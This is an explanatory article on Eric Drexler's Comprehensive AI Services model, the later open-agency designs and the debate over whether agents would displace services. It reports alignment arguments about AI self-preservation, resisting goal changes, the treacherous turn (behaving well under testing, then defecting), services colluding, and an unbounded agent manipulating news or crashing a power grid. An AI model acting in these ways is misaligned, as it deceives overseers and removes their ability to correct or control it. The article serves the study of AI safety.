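# Comprehensive AI Services and the open-agency designs that followed it

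## Superintelligence as an agent, and where the alternative came from

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, set out in a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued there that superintelligence, meaning ability beyond the human level at essentially every task, could come from a growing set of AI services. Each service delivers a bounded result for some task with bounded resources in bounded time, and some of the services develop new ones. On this model general capability needs no single machine with long-term goals of its own. (The Center for AI Safety uses the same abbreviation but has nothing to do with the model.)

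Later proposals reused parts of the model. In Drexler's open agency model, separate AI systems propose plans, criticize them and carry them out, while people choose among the plans. David "davidad" Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture adds a mathematical model of the world. People would check an AI's policy, its rule for choosing actions, against this world model before deploying it. Guaranteed safe AI extends this check to a family of designs that aim for quantitative safety guarantees. The main objection to dividing up the work is that a single capable agent might do it better, in which case people will build the agent.

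### The utility-maximizing agent

For most of the 2010s, people who worried about superintelligence pictured a single agent. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to bring about some goal. The two writers who did most to establish this view were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Drexler's report in *Book Review* (2019), remembered Bostrom's book as a readable overview of what everyone had been thinking up to then.

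The formal core of the picture comes from decision theory. The agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number, and it has beliefs P, which give the probability of each outcome o if it takes an action a. It takes the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence prefers an even chance of 300 clips or none to a guaranteed 100, because the gamble yields 150 clips on average.

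John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this formula much of its authority in the 1940s. They proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (it can rank any two gambles, its rankings never run in a circle, and so on), then the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The theorem does not restrict what that function is about, which could be the next five seconds or the rest of cosmic history. The 2010s picture of superintelligence added an assumption about this. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote that the standard arguments concern one agent "doing open-ended optimisation", which means pushing the world toward its goal without any limit of time or scope.

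### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The argument that such a machine would be dangerous rests mostly on two theses that Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A system far cleverer than any human could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On this definition, someone who believes in objective moral facts, and thinks that whoever grasps them must be moved by them, can still accept the thesis, because a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be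 stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is a claim about what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. He did think that sand-counting would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily be good, but it gives no reason by itself to expect harm from a machine built to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis gives that reason. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means raise the chance of achieving almost any goal. For example, a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, would benefit from more computers and from the energy and matter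 to run and build them. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2013) uses this example and adds Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that the AI need not hate you, but you are "made of atoms" that it could put to another use.

Self-preservation is one example. If an agent's goal lies in the future, it can usually make success more likely only if it is still running then. So the options in which it keeps running tend to have higher expected utility, even if its utility function puts no value on its own survival. Much the same argument applies to the goal itself. An agent that will have different goals next year is less likely to serve its present ones then, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. Bostrom lists exceptions here too. An agent might alter its own goals to win the trust of others, for instance, or because storing part of its utility function takes more resources than that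 part is ever likely to justify.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described an earlier version of the idea in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom kept the substance but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file their tax returns to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

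Bostrom's argument that agents will tend to preserve themselves requires their final goals to extend into the future. An agent whose only goal is to finish translating a page gains almost nothing from existing next year. Drexler later used the orthogonality thesis to challenge instrumental convergence on this point. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that ends when its task is done.

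### Self-improvement and the treacherous turn

Greater intelligence helps with nearly any goal, so an agent as good as its makers at designing AI would have both the skill and the motive to improve itself. Each improvement would also make it better at improving itself further. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected this loop to carry AI past the human level quickly, and they described a "computing overhang" that could make the change even more sudden. If computers keep getting cheaper while the right software proves very hard to find, then when somebody finds it there will be enough idle hardware to run a huge number of copies, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

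An agent that gets far enough ahead has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody can stop it. Ordinary testing gives little protection in this scenario, and Bostrom explains why with a story in *Superintelligence* (2014). For years, automated systems become safer as they get smarter, with cars crashing less and military robots hitting fewer bystanders. A research group then tests a "seed AI", a system meant to grow by improving itself, in a closed environment, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. The group lets it out, with disastrous results. While the system was weak, good behaviour served its goals whatever they were, so its good behaviour in the tests was no evidence of what it would do once it was strong. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour the treacherous turn.

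A treacherous turn does not require the system to plan deception from the start. In another of Bostrom's cases, the system's final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being helpful and pleasant and by earning money, and each gain in ability makes the sponsor happier in the intended way. Then it becomes able to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully.

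If all this is right, safety depends on the very hard task of putting the right values into the utility function before the agent becomes too strong to correct. Yudkowsky called a machine with such values Friendly AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom considered confining the machine instead, but thought this useful only as an extra precaution. To keep it confined, people would have to outwit a superhuman intelligence. And if one team has built and confined such a system, other teams are probably close behind and may be less careful.

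Some people had looked for a way to avoid building an agent. An oracle AI would only answer questions. A tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed in 2012, would work out and display options for a person to act on, much as a route planner does. Critics objected that a plan from a superintelligent tool would be a long series of innocuous-looking steps, such as funding a laboratory or sending an email. *Tools versus agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the people choosing among such plans would therefore depend on the tool's own summaries of them. Bostrom's book considers these alternatives in a chapter on oracles and tools, and has another chapter on worlds with many powerful actors. But the theory was built on the single agent, and most of the early technical work on alignment focused on that case.

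### Drexler and the Future of Humanity Institute

*Superintelligence* did more than any other book to spread the agent picture. Bostrom wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that he founded in 2005 and directed until it closed in April 2024. Drexler developed the best-known alternative at the same institute. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he mentioned that his office was across the hall from Bostrom's.

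Drexler was by then much better known for his work on molecular engineering. He published his first paper on the subject in 1981, wrote the popular book *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and earned a doctorate at MIT with a dissertation that became the textbook *Nanosystems*, as he recounts in *About the Author*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee. The two talked about AI safety around 1990, and Minsky told him to write the ideas up. Drexler told his audience in 2018 that, after "decades of procrastination", he had only just got round to it.

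Drexler had already been through a similar argument about nanotechnology. *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", very small mobile machines that bond atoms into whatever pattern one wants and could, in a claim quoted by GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". They could also copy themselves, and swarms of self-copying machines became the popular image of the field and its dangers. Scientists including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley attacked the idea as impossible. Drexler's later work describes what he calls atomically precise manufacturing, which is closer to a factory: specialized equipment makes products, and no machine has to move around freely or copy itself. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded in 2015, he insisted that this programme did not involve a "universal assembler", and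 he described a staged route to it that would start with biological molecules that work like crude 3D printers in solution.

Ngo, who had been discussing CAIS with Drexler for some months, noticed that CAIS relates to recursively self-improving superintelligence as factory-like manufacturing relates to self-replicating nanomachines. In both cases Drexler keeps the enormous capability but places it in a system of production with people around it, rather than in a self-contained entity. The parallel helps explain where Drexler's instincts came from, but it is not evidence that AI will develop in the same way. Ngo, who was sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions, did not present it as evidence.

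Drexler said in the 2018 talk that the agent picture arose because nobody knew what advanced AI systems would look like when people first thought about them. People started from the one example of intelligence they had, "actors in the world like ourselves", and abstracted from it until they reached the rational, utility-directed agent. By 2018 there were real systems to look at, and they came out of research and development and performed particular tasks. The criticism has some force, since Bostrom's 2012 paper itself opens with a warning against anthropomorphism. Bostrom was warning readers not to expect a machine to have human motives, whereas Drexler thinks that even expecting a single actor with motives is a projection from the human case.

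### From shared drafts to a report

A small community knew about CAIS before it was published. Drexler wrote the text as a series of Google Docs, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers, and released them between December 2016 and November 2018. He also gave talks on it at OpenAI, at DeepMind and to the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area. The report reflects these origins in its forty loosely connected sections with declarative titles, and Drexler says in the preface that he made little effort to credit earlier ideas or make his terms consistent. He presented the framework at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, and the institute published the report that month.

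Drexler pictured specialized systems for specialized services, but more general models were emerging around the time his report appeared. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained for, and its successors soon combined translation, programming and conversation in one model. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett excuses Drexler for leaving out such general models, because adapting one language model to many uses had caught on only months before the report was published.

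The main documents in the story, with one event among them, are these:

- January 2019: Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*. Rohin Shah's summary follows on 8 January and Ngo's critique on 12 January.
- February 2019: the economist Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*
- November 2022: Drexler's *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*.
- December 2022: Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.
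- February 2023: Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*.
- September 2023: Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems*.
- January 2024: the programme thesis for Safeguarded AI, the research programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.
- April 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- May 2024: *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues.
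- December 2025: *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, on general capability that emerges from groups of less capable agents.

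## Drexler's case that AI services add up to general intelligence

In the 2019 report, Drexler asks what happens if research and development keeps producing AI systems that perform particular tasks, and those systems become far more capable. He argues that research and development will itself become a set of automated tasks. He presents the resulting pool of services as an alternative account of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and uses "AGI agent" for the single, goal-driven system in the older account.

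### Research that speeds up research

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good called the runaway improvement of machines by machines an "intelligence explosion". Drexler accepts that one could happen. In section 1 he disputes only the common assumption that a single machine must drive it by improving itself. In his alternative, if AI gradually becomes able to do every human task, it will also become able to do the parts of AI research that people still do, and AI research will speed up.

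Section 10 describes a loop in which AI tools speed up AI development. Researchers produce general building blocks such as algorithms, network architectures and training methods. Developers combine some of these with existing components, train the result on data for a particular task, measure its performance and revise it. Some of the products, such as translators and driving systems, go to users. Others are tools for AI development, such as a system that searches for better architectures. Researchers and developers use these to produce the next round of tools sooner. Each tool helps build other systems and doesn't need to modify itself. The technology as a whole improves, as it already does when many separate research groups use one another's results.

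Parts of the loop were already running by the time of the report. In his 2018 talk, Drexler described systems that had learned to assemble neural networks better than human designers could, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward signal). A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run, would require human judgment, but DeepMind then published a method that did it better than people. According to the report, people still had to define the range of designs for the software to search, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But even partial automation shortens the time from an insight to a tested result. He expected people to move gradually from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

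The tasks in the loop are only loosely connected. Designing a chip, building a benchmark and inventing a training algorithm take different skills, and none requires competence at everything. The loop could produce an AGI agent, but it does not need one to run. Drexler argues that putting the whole loop inside one agent would make the job harder, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". Engineers would still have to automate every task, and they would also have to integrate the tasks tightly and make the combined system autonomous.

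This is a good reply to the view that runaway progress requires a self-improving agent, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. In a table on his January 2019 slides, Drexler described the takeoff in agent models as "Autonomous, abrupt" and in service models as "Managed, potentially swift". Calling it "managed" assumes that people keep some control over the process. In section 24 of the report, he argues that they can do so by setting the aims of basic research and monitoring its results from outside the loop, without slowing the research down.

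### What makes the services comprehensive

Drexler gets general intelligence from AI services by including the service of developing new services. Without it, any list of services would fall short, because somebody will want something that is not on the list. In section 3 he equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A person who learns to program is changed by the learning, but a computing system can gain a capability when a development service builds a separate program that has it, and the development service stays as it was. Development services can also build other development services, a regress that he calls "loopy, not infinite". He describes the resulting range of services as "asymptotically comprehensive". In the 2018 talk he admitted that he was probably abusing the word "asymptotic", by which he meant that the scope and skill of the services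 keep growing toward any limit one names.

A large pool of services also needs some way to find the right one for a job. Section 39 proposes a method that deep learning already uses widely. Neural networks often represent an image, a sentence or a product as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions. Training places similar things close together. Drexler suggests putting tasks and services into one shared space, so that each service lies near the tasks that it does well. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task vector t and a service vector s it is

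sim(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, and in a space with many dimensions it is close to 0 for almost any two vectors chosen at random. In a three-dimensional toy example, a task is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and three services are at (0.6, 0.8, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their similarities to the task are 0.96, 0.8 and 0, so the system sends the task to the first service. Real tasks would need many more dimensions. For example, a request to find the pedestrians in a street scene also involves the form of the output, the acceptable delay, the size of the model and whether lives depend on the answer. Developers would train the task and service vectors together until the distance between a task and a service predicted how well the service performed the task.

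On this picture, each service covers a region of the space of tasks like a tile, and a broader service is a larger tile. Some tasks will fall into gaps, and a second layer of services trains new services for them. Training requires data and computing time, but the new service then fills the gap. If no known training method suits a task, it goes to AI research services, which search through architectures, training algorithms and data sets. These cover more ground but are slower and need more resources. The whole set can therefore be general even though no single service is.

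Drexler supports the proposal with systems that were working in 2018. The retailer Alibaba matched customers to products by nearness in a vector space containing billions of items and customers. The search algorithm could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. In a translation model by Shazeer and colleagues (2017), a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of thousands of small "expert" networks, which specialized without anyone assigning them subjects.

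These examples show that matching works at scale for products and pieces of sentences. They are weaker evidence that it would work for a request to design a spacecraft, where much of the difficulty is breaking the request into pieces that some service can handle. Drexler leaves that work to higher-level services that delegate to others and coordinate them. He thinks the picture of tiles would remain useful even if engineers found a better way of matching than the vector mechanism. The 2023 restatement *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* keeps the central claim that general intelligence can be a property of flexible systems of services.

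### Capable parts without a common goal

A sceptic may suspect that a superintelligent service is already an agent, or that a large enough collection of services will behave like one. Sections 2 and 6 address both concerns.

In section 2, Drexler objects that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve those problems. Learning and competence nearly always go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. They train a system and then release a version that stays fixed while it works. Many copies can send their experience back to a central development process, which trains an upgrade and tests it before anyone installs it.

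This matters for safety because a fixed system cannot drift away from the version its developers tested. But a system that could tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two, even if it learned nothing in between. Drexler therefore also needs his arguments about the goals of services and the information they receive.

In Section 6, Drexler argues that even a highly rational system need not maximize a utility function over the future of the world. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is often taken to mean that it must, but Drexler replies that the theorem requires very little. A system that never acts satisfies it, as does one that acts only once, since a single choice cannot contradict another. Even a translation system that drew on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives would only turn one string of text into another.

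A system made up of rational agents need not act like a single rational agent. Drexler points out that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and that rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. The prisoner's dilemma is the textbook case, though he does not spell it out. Two agents can each help or hold back. If both help, each gets 2. If both hold back, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. A single agent whose utility rose with both payoffs would not choose that result.

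Such conflict can benefit the people who use the services. One service can propose a plan while another looks for faults in it, and a client can question either of them separately. Modelling the pair as a single agent leaves out that option. (Section 20 discusses whether the two might secretly cooperate.) These points show that a system of services need not be a utility maximizer, but they don't show that it won't become one. Drexler acknowledges this gap, noting that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser systems, so the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour has to be a real concern.

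### Holding services to their tasks

People who worry about superintelligence usually regard strong optimization as a source of danger. In section 8 Drexler argues that for a bounded task it can do the opposite. Engineers who optimize a car for racing end up with something that cannot carry a busload of passengers. Developers can likewise score an AI service on its costs as well as its results. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be

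score = task quality − a × resources used − b × unwanted effects,

where a and b set how heavily the costs count. Suppose that a translation system has a capacity for long-range planning, which takes computing power and does nothing for the translations. It lowers the score, so the harder the developers optimize, the more surely they remove it. They can also set a well above the market price of computing in order to get a leaner system. Optimized components, Drexler writes in section 11, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

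Drexler argues that optimizing a system for a task will remove abilities the task doesn't need, provided the objective is bounded and the score counts the costs. This also requires that off-task abilities be a net burden. If a general ability to plan improves a system's translations, or comes with learning from broad text and adds no burden, the same optimization will keep it. Drexler partly allows for this in section 21, where he says that good translation may require knowledge of almost everything. There he relies on the limits of the task rather than on limits to what the system knows.

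In Section 9, Drexler responds to the objection that nobody understands what goes on inside a neural network. He expects that to remain true and proposes controlling what information a system receives and keeps. Except for what it can infer, a system cannot output information that it did not receive in training or in use. Inference has limits, since a system cannot work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. The same restriction applies to groups of systems, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also start every job from the same saved state, so that nothing accumulates from one job to the next.

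Another control is to supply a separate, well-tested tool for a particular function. A system trained with the tool has little need to develop a hidden version of its own, and people can see when it uses the tool. A system that organizes food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for making neurotoxins can set off an alarm. Drexler lists these measures without claiming that any of them is sufficient. He has no measure of how much a superintelligent system could infer from scraps of information, and the boundary is least useful for services that need broad knowledge to do their work.

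Section 22 adds a screening step for plans that affect people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had observed that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Drexler proposes training a model on this material, from news and novels to court records and advice columns, so that it can predict how people would react to a described action or event. Volunteers could try to fool the model with difficult cases, and developers would train it further on its mistakes. A planning system, or the people overseeing it, would use the model to check proposals before acting. The model itself would only make predictions. When Drexler presented the idea at DeepMind, the company's co-founder Shane Legg remarked that the classic disaster scenarios assume "superintelligence without common sense".

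Such a model should catch a plan to cure cancer that involves kidnapping people for experiments, because the kidnapping is part of the plan. It could miss a harm that nobody predicted, since judging an outcome is different from foreseeing it, as Drexler points out in section 23. It could also miss a harm that the plan's description leaves out, a problem critics had raised about tool AI. Drexler expects approval to be fairly easy to model for self-driving cars and perhaps intractable for projects with broad effects on human affairs, where people disagree about what they want.

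### A worked case: engineering design

Section 26 brings these ideas together in one example. Drexler picks engineering design because a good design system would need the very abilities that Bostrom found dangerous in an oracle. It would model the outside world, make plans and talk to people. Suppose that a town wants a footbridge. (The bridge is only an illustration, but the division of labour is Drexler's.)

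The townspeople explain what they want to a conversational service, and can include sketches and references to other bridges. The service turns this into an informal description. A specification service translates the description into formal objectives and constraints, such as the span, load and budget, then translates these back so that the town can check and revise its request. The core of the system repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. It also applies general constraints that nobody thought to mention. New designs go into a shared library in abstract form, where later projects can find them. Other services screen the best candidates and compare them with competing designs before anyone builds. Experience with the finished bridge helps a development service improve the design system for future clients.

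Drexler describes what the components do but does not list what each one lacks. The table's last column applies his principle, from sections 9 and 20, that a system should get only the information relevant to its task.

| Component | Receives | Produces | Need never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational service | Speech, sketches, gestures, references to earlier designs | An informal description of what the client wants | The controls of any building equipment |
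| Specification service | The informal description and the client's revisions | Formal objectives and constraints | Anything about the client beyond the request |
| Generate-and-test core | The specification, physical models, designs from the library | Scored candidate designs | Who the client is, or how to reach them |
| Screening services | Candidate and competing designs, predictions of human approval | Comparisons and warnings about risks | Private messages from the core |
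| Development service | Combined experience from many finished projects | Tested upgrades to the design system | The controls of any current project |

None of these components has the task of improving itself or of maximizing a utility function over states of the world. The core does plan, but its task ends once it has scored its designs, so it does not need long-lasting goals to design a bridge that may stand for a century.

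Drexler also argues that the arrangement is no more complicated than a single agent would be. An AGI agent with engineering skills would have to do all the same work inside a black box. Human engineers divide the work in much the same way. He expects real systems to divide it further, since designing a computer chip has little in common with designing an aircraft's structure or a chemical synthesis.

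The arrangement is weakest where the specification is incomplete. A very strong search may find a design that scores well because it violates a requirement nobody wrote down. The defences are the general constraints in the core, the screening services and the people who can reject a design, and all of them work only as well as they can recognize a bad one. Drexler regards human oversight as part of the product, since a bridge that nobody wants is a failed design, so he does not expect developers to be tempted to remove it as a hindrance. But he grants that oversight is not enough, because people can approve things that harm them, as they already do with foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of health.

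### What an AGI agent would add

If services can do all this, Drexler argues, AGI agents offer "no compelling value", as the title of Section 12 puts it. He considers two reasons for thinking that they are nevertheless unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI will produce them almost automatically. He answers that the research loop improves AI without any such agent. The second is that they would be uniquely useful. He replies that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that a general capacity to develop services can supply any of it. Section 11 adds that a system would have to be good at developing AI before it could become dangerous by improving itself, and its makers could immediately use that skill to speed up their ordinary research.

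According to section 13, AGI agents also add complexity. Both models need the same functions, including the ability to carry out open-ended AI research. The agent model also requires all these functions to fit inside one autonomous system, whose goals must motivate every useful task and no harmful one. Drexler thinks the agent looks simpler only because the theory assumes an unexplained breakthrough instead of accounting for the work needed to build it.

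Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler stipulates that the "C" in CAIS covers as much as the "G" in AGI, and that the services include a seamless interface to all the others. He therefore says that anyone who claims an agent could do more has misunderstood the model or rejected it, for example as infeasible. But even if a set of services could eventually do everything that an agent can do, it might cost more, take longer to build or work less smoothly, and any of these could be a compelling reason to build the agent. Whether services would have these disadvantages is an empirical question, and Drexler's evidence on it consists mainly of the benefits of specialization in human organizations and in the software of the time.

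Drexler writes that AGI will probably arrive "unless actively prevented". Scientific curiosity and the old dream of building AGI agents both motivate people to try, and comprehensive services would make it easier. But he claims that military and economic competition do not in themselves require AGI agents. In section 27 he extends this claim to strategic decisions, which he expects leaders to keep for themselves.

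### The risks that Drexler concedes

The most direct risk Drexler describes in section 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", is that someone uses the services to build a dangerous AGI agent. He hopes that by then other services will be able to help contain it, an idea he develops in section 32. People can also do harm with services that work as intended. Criminals and hostile states would have better tools, and a service that is useful to one person may threaten another's job, privacy or security. He also worries about harmful services that people welcome, such as addictive games and streams of messages chosen for appeal rather than truth. He suspects this problem may be intractable, because any remedy involves deciding what is good for other people.

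Drexler is least sure about combinations of services that start to act like an agent without anyone planning it. He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems, and calls for research on the conditions under which such behaviour arises. People might also create agent-like systems on purpose. In section 18, he imagines a system with full access to the internet, trained by reinforcement learning to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Such a system provides a service to its owner, but its task has no natural limit. The safety of Drexler's model therefore depends on people choosing bounded tasks, which the technology does not force them to do.

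### Forecast and advice

Drexler called the framework "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" on his slides, and he explains in section 4 of the report how the two parts fit together. He argues that AI already advances through increasingly automated research and delivers services, and that this pattern can continue up to superintelligent capability without a sudden break. He recommends that developers deliberately keep to the pattern, with separate components, competition between them and bounded tasks. Drexler thinks it fortunate that the description and the recommendation agree, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that fits what they are already doing.

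Some of Drexler's wording blurs the difference between what will happen and what could. In the heading of Section 29, he writes that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. He is firmer in the afterword, where he calls it a robust conclusion that we should expect such services to precede advanced general agents. The difference matters because his claims can fail separately. If companies build powerful general agents first, his forecast is wrong, but it could still be true that services would have done the same work more safely. His advice would then be much harder to follow, since developers would have to abandon the industry's existing direction.

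## The critics' case that agents would displace services

Researchers were arguing about Drexler's model before he published it. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, from 2017, finds some merit in the ideas but recommends much more uncertainty about AI than Drexler's texts often imply. In January 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah posted a summary of the final report on LessWrong, and much of the debate took place in the comments below it. Shah had found the 210-page report so hard to understand that he read it three or four times. The forum's moderators added Shah's summary to their recommended posts. One of them disagreed with large parts of the report but called it among the most interesting things written on AI alignment in the past year.

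Scott Alexander's *Book Review* followed in August. The ideas now seemed like common sense to him, and it worried him that he hadn't thought of them when he read Bostrom in 2014. But he expected pressure to build the more powerful agent eventually, and could not understand why Drexler disagreed. He ended without a firm view. Some readers told him Bostrom had been right all along, and many pointed him to an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen.

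In that essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern calls reliance on non-agent AI a "highly unstable equilibrium". This could mean that customers abandon services because agents do the same work better. It could mean that services are so easy to convert into an agent that somebody does it, even if the agent is no better at ordinary work. Or it could mean that competition pushes people out of one decision after another, until nobody is really choosing among the services' proposals. Any of these could be true without the others, and Drexler's critics argued for all three.

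### Agents that choose what to learn

Gwern uses "agent" broadly, for any AI that chooses actions. An agent's obvious advantage over a tool AI is that it saves people from having to act on the answers themselves. Gwern's more original argument is that choosing actions also makes a system better at finding answers. A neural network can choose which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard case and which examples to learn from next. Another system can choose the network's architecture. Gwern cites dozens of papers in which choices like these improved the results.

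The gain can be very large in active learning, where a system chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose it has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels to locate the change to within ε. If it can choose the examples, it can always pick the middle of the remaining interval, and it needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, that is about ten labels instead of about a thousand.

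Gwern's practical example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, because it could explore positions that never came up in those games. Gwern also argues more generally that an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

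Shah replied that the services in Drexler's model get most of these benefits too, because some of them improve the others. Drexler had made a similar point in section 18 of the report, noting that researchers had used reinforcement learning to train attention in vision networks and to direct how a network uses its memory. That training produced components with no goals in the outside world.

Most of Gwern's examples fit Drexler's research loop, which needs no AGI agent. They show that a system benefits from choosing where to look and what to learn, but not that it benefits from having its own long-term goals, which are what make an AGI agent dangerous. The general argument also concerns the best possible agent and omits the cost of building or controlling it. Still, Shah agreed with Gwern's conclusion more than with Drexler's. He expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services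 wherever possible.

### Integrated systems against structured ones

Shah's own objection was about those boundaries. In end-to-end training, developers train one system on a whole task instead of building it from separately designed parts. This approach had already overtaken more structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Shah thought services would arrive first, because structured methods need less computing power. But he expected a single integrated agent to outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

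Two years later Shah put the claim more carefully. For any task, he argued, an integrated system with enough data, computing power and model size does better than a structured one on the kind of cases it was trained on. Harder tasks need more of all three. So at any moment, structured systems would handle the most complex tasks that AI could do. As resources grew, integrated systems would take over those tasks, but by then people would have found harder ones for the structured systems. He expected this pattern to last until AI was a little beyond human level. He granted that structured systems cope better with situations unlike their training.

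Drexler had tried to answer this kind of objection in section 17. He asks what it would mean to train a fully general system end to end, when holding conversations, driving cars and doing AI research have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. He thinks it is more promising to train separate competences in depth and then combine them. For example, driving data will rarely include a child chasing a ball into the road, but a model of human behaviour that has also learned from playgrounds can predict that children will do this.

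He added in emails to Shah that most fields of knowledge, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, have few direct links. When two skills need to work closely together, developers can train the services jointly or let them exchange vectors of numbers instead of words. Whatever makes integration work inside an agent should also work between services.

This last reply weakens Drexler's case for safety. Shah pointed out that closer integration makes services harder to understand and makes it harder to say what information each one lacks. A commenter on his summary described how this could happen with a language service that supplies a keyboard's autocorrect, a translator and several text classifiers, and learns from the errors they send back. The whole network improves, but Shah expected the shared representation to become less and less readable to people. A system could therefore still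 nominally consist of services after losing the boundaries that people rely on to control it.

Drexler and Shah were partly addressing different questions. Shah was discussing performance on a particular task, while Drexler was discussing the best way to cover all tasks. Drexler's answer fails if training a system on many tasks at once makes it better at each one. General language models soon made that possibility hard to dismiss, as Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*.

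In 2019 there was little direct evidence either way. The blogger Peter McCluskey proposed a test in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). A self-driving car should contain more than ten independently trained machine-learning modules if Drexler was right about modularity, and fewer if he was wrong. McCluskey looked briefly for the number but didn't find it.

### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on CAIS*, published on LessWrong, Richard Ngo argues that setting boundaries between services poses a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

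Ngo's argument about weak services starts from the fact that many tasks don't divide neatly. His example was writing the critique itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much of what he knew, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold it while another wrote the essay. He accepted that an advanced AI might have modules, but he thought a system required to have modules with jobs people could understand would lose to one that had learned its own internal structure. Without that requirement, he added, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and the combination would be as unsafe as any other agent.

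He also thought that services would tend to merge. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same ones, it is more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining.

The other half of the dilemma appears when somebody has to combine the modules. Ngo imagined an overseer service that allocates work to all the others. It would need superhuman planning ability and broad knowledge of the world, and it might have to follow a project from start to finish. If such a system had goals of its own, it would already have the abilities it needed to pursue them.

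Shah answered that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task, such as translation, and that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo had anticipated this reply and said the disagreement would then be about how well such a divided overseer could compete. Shah agreed that everything depended on whether tasks can be decomposed.

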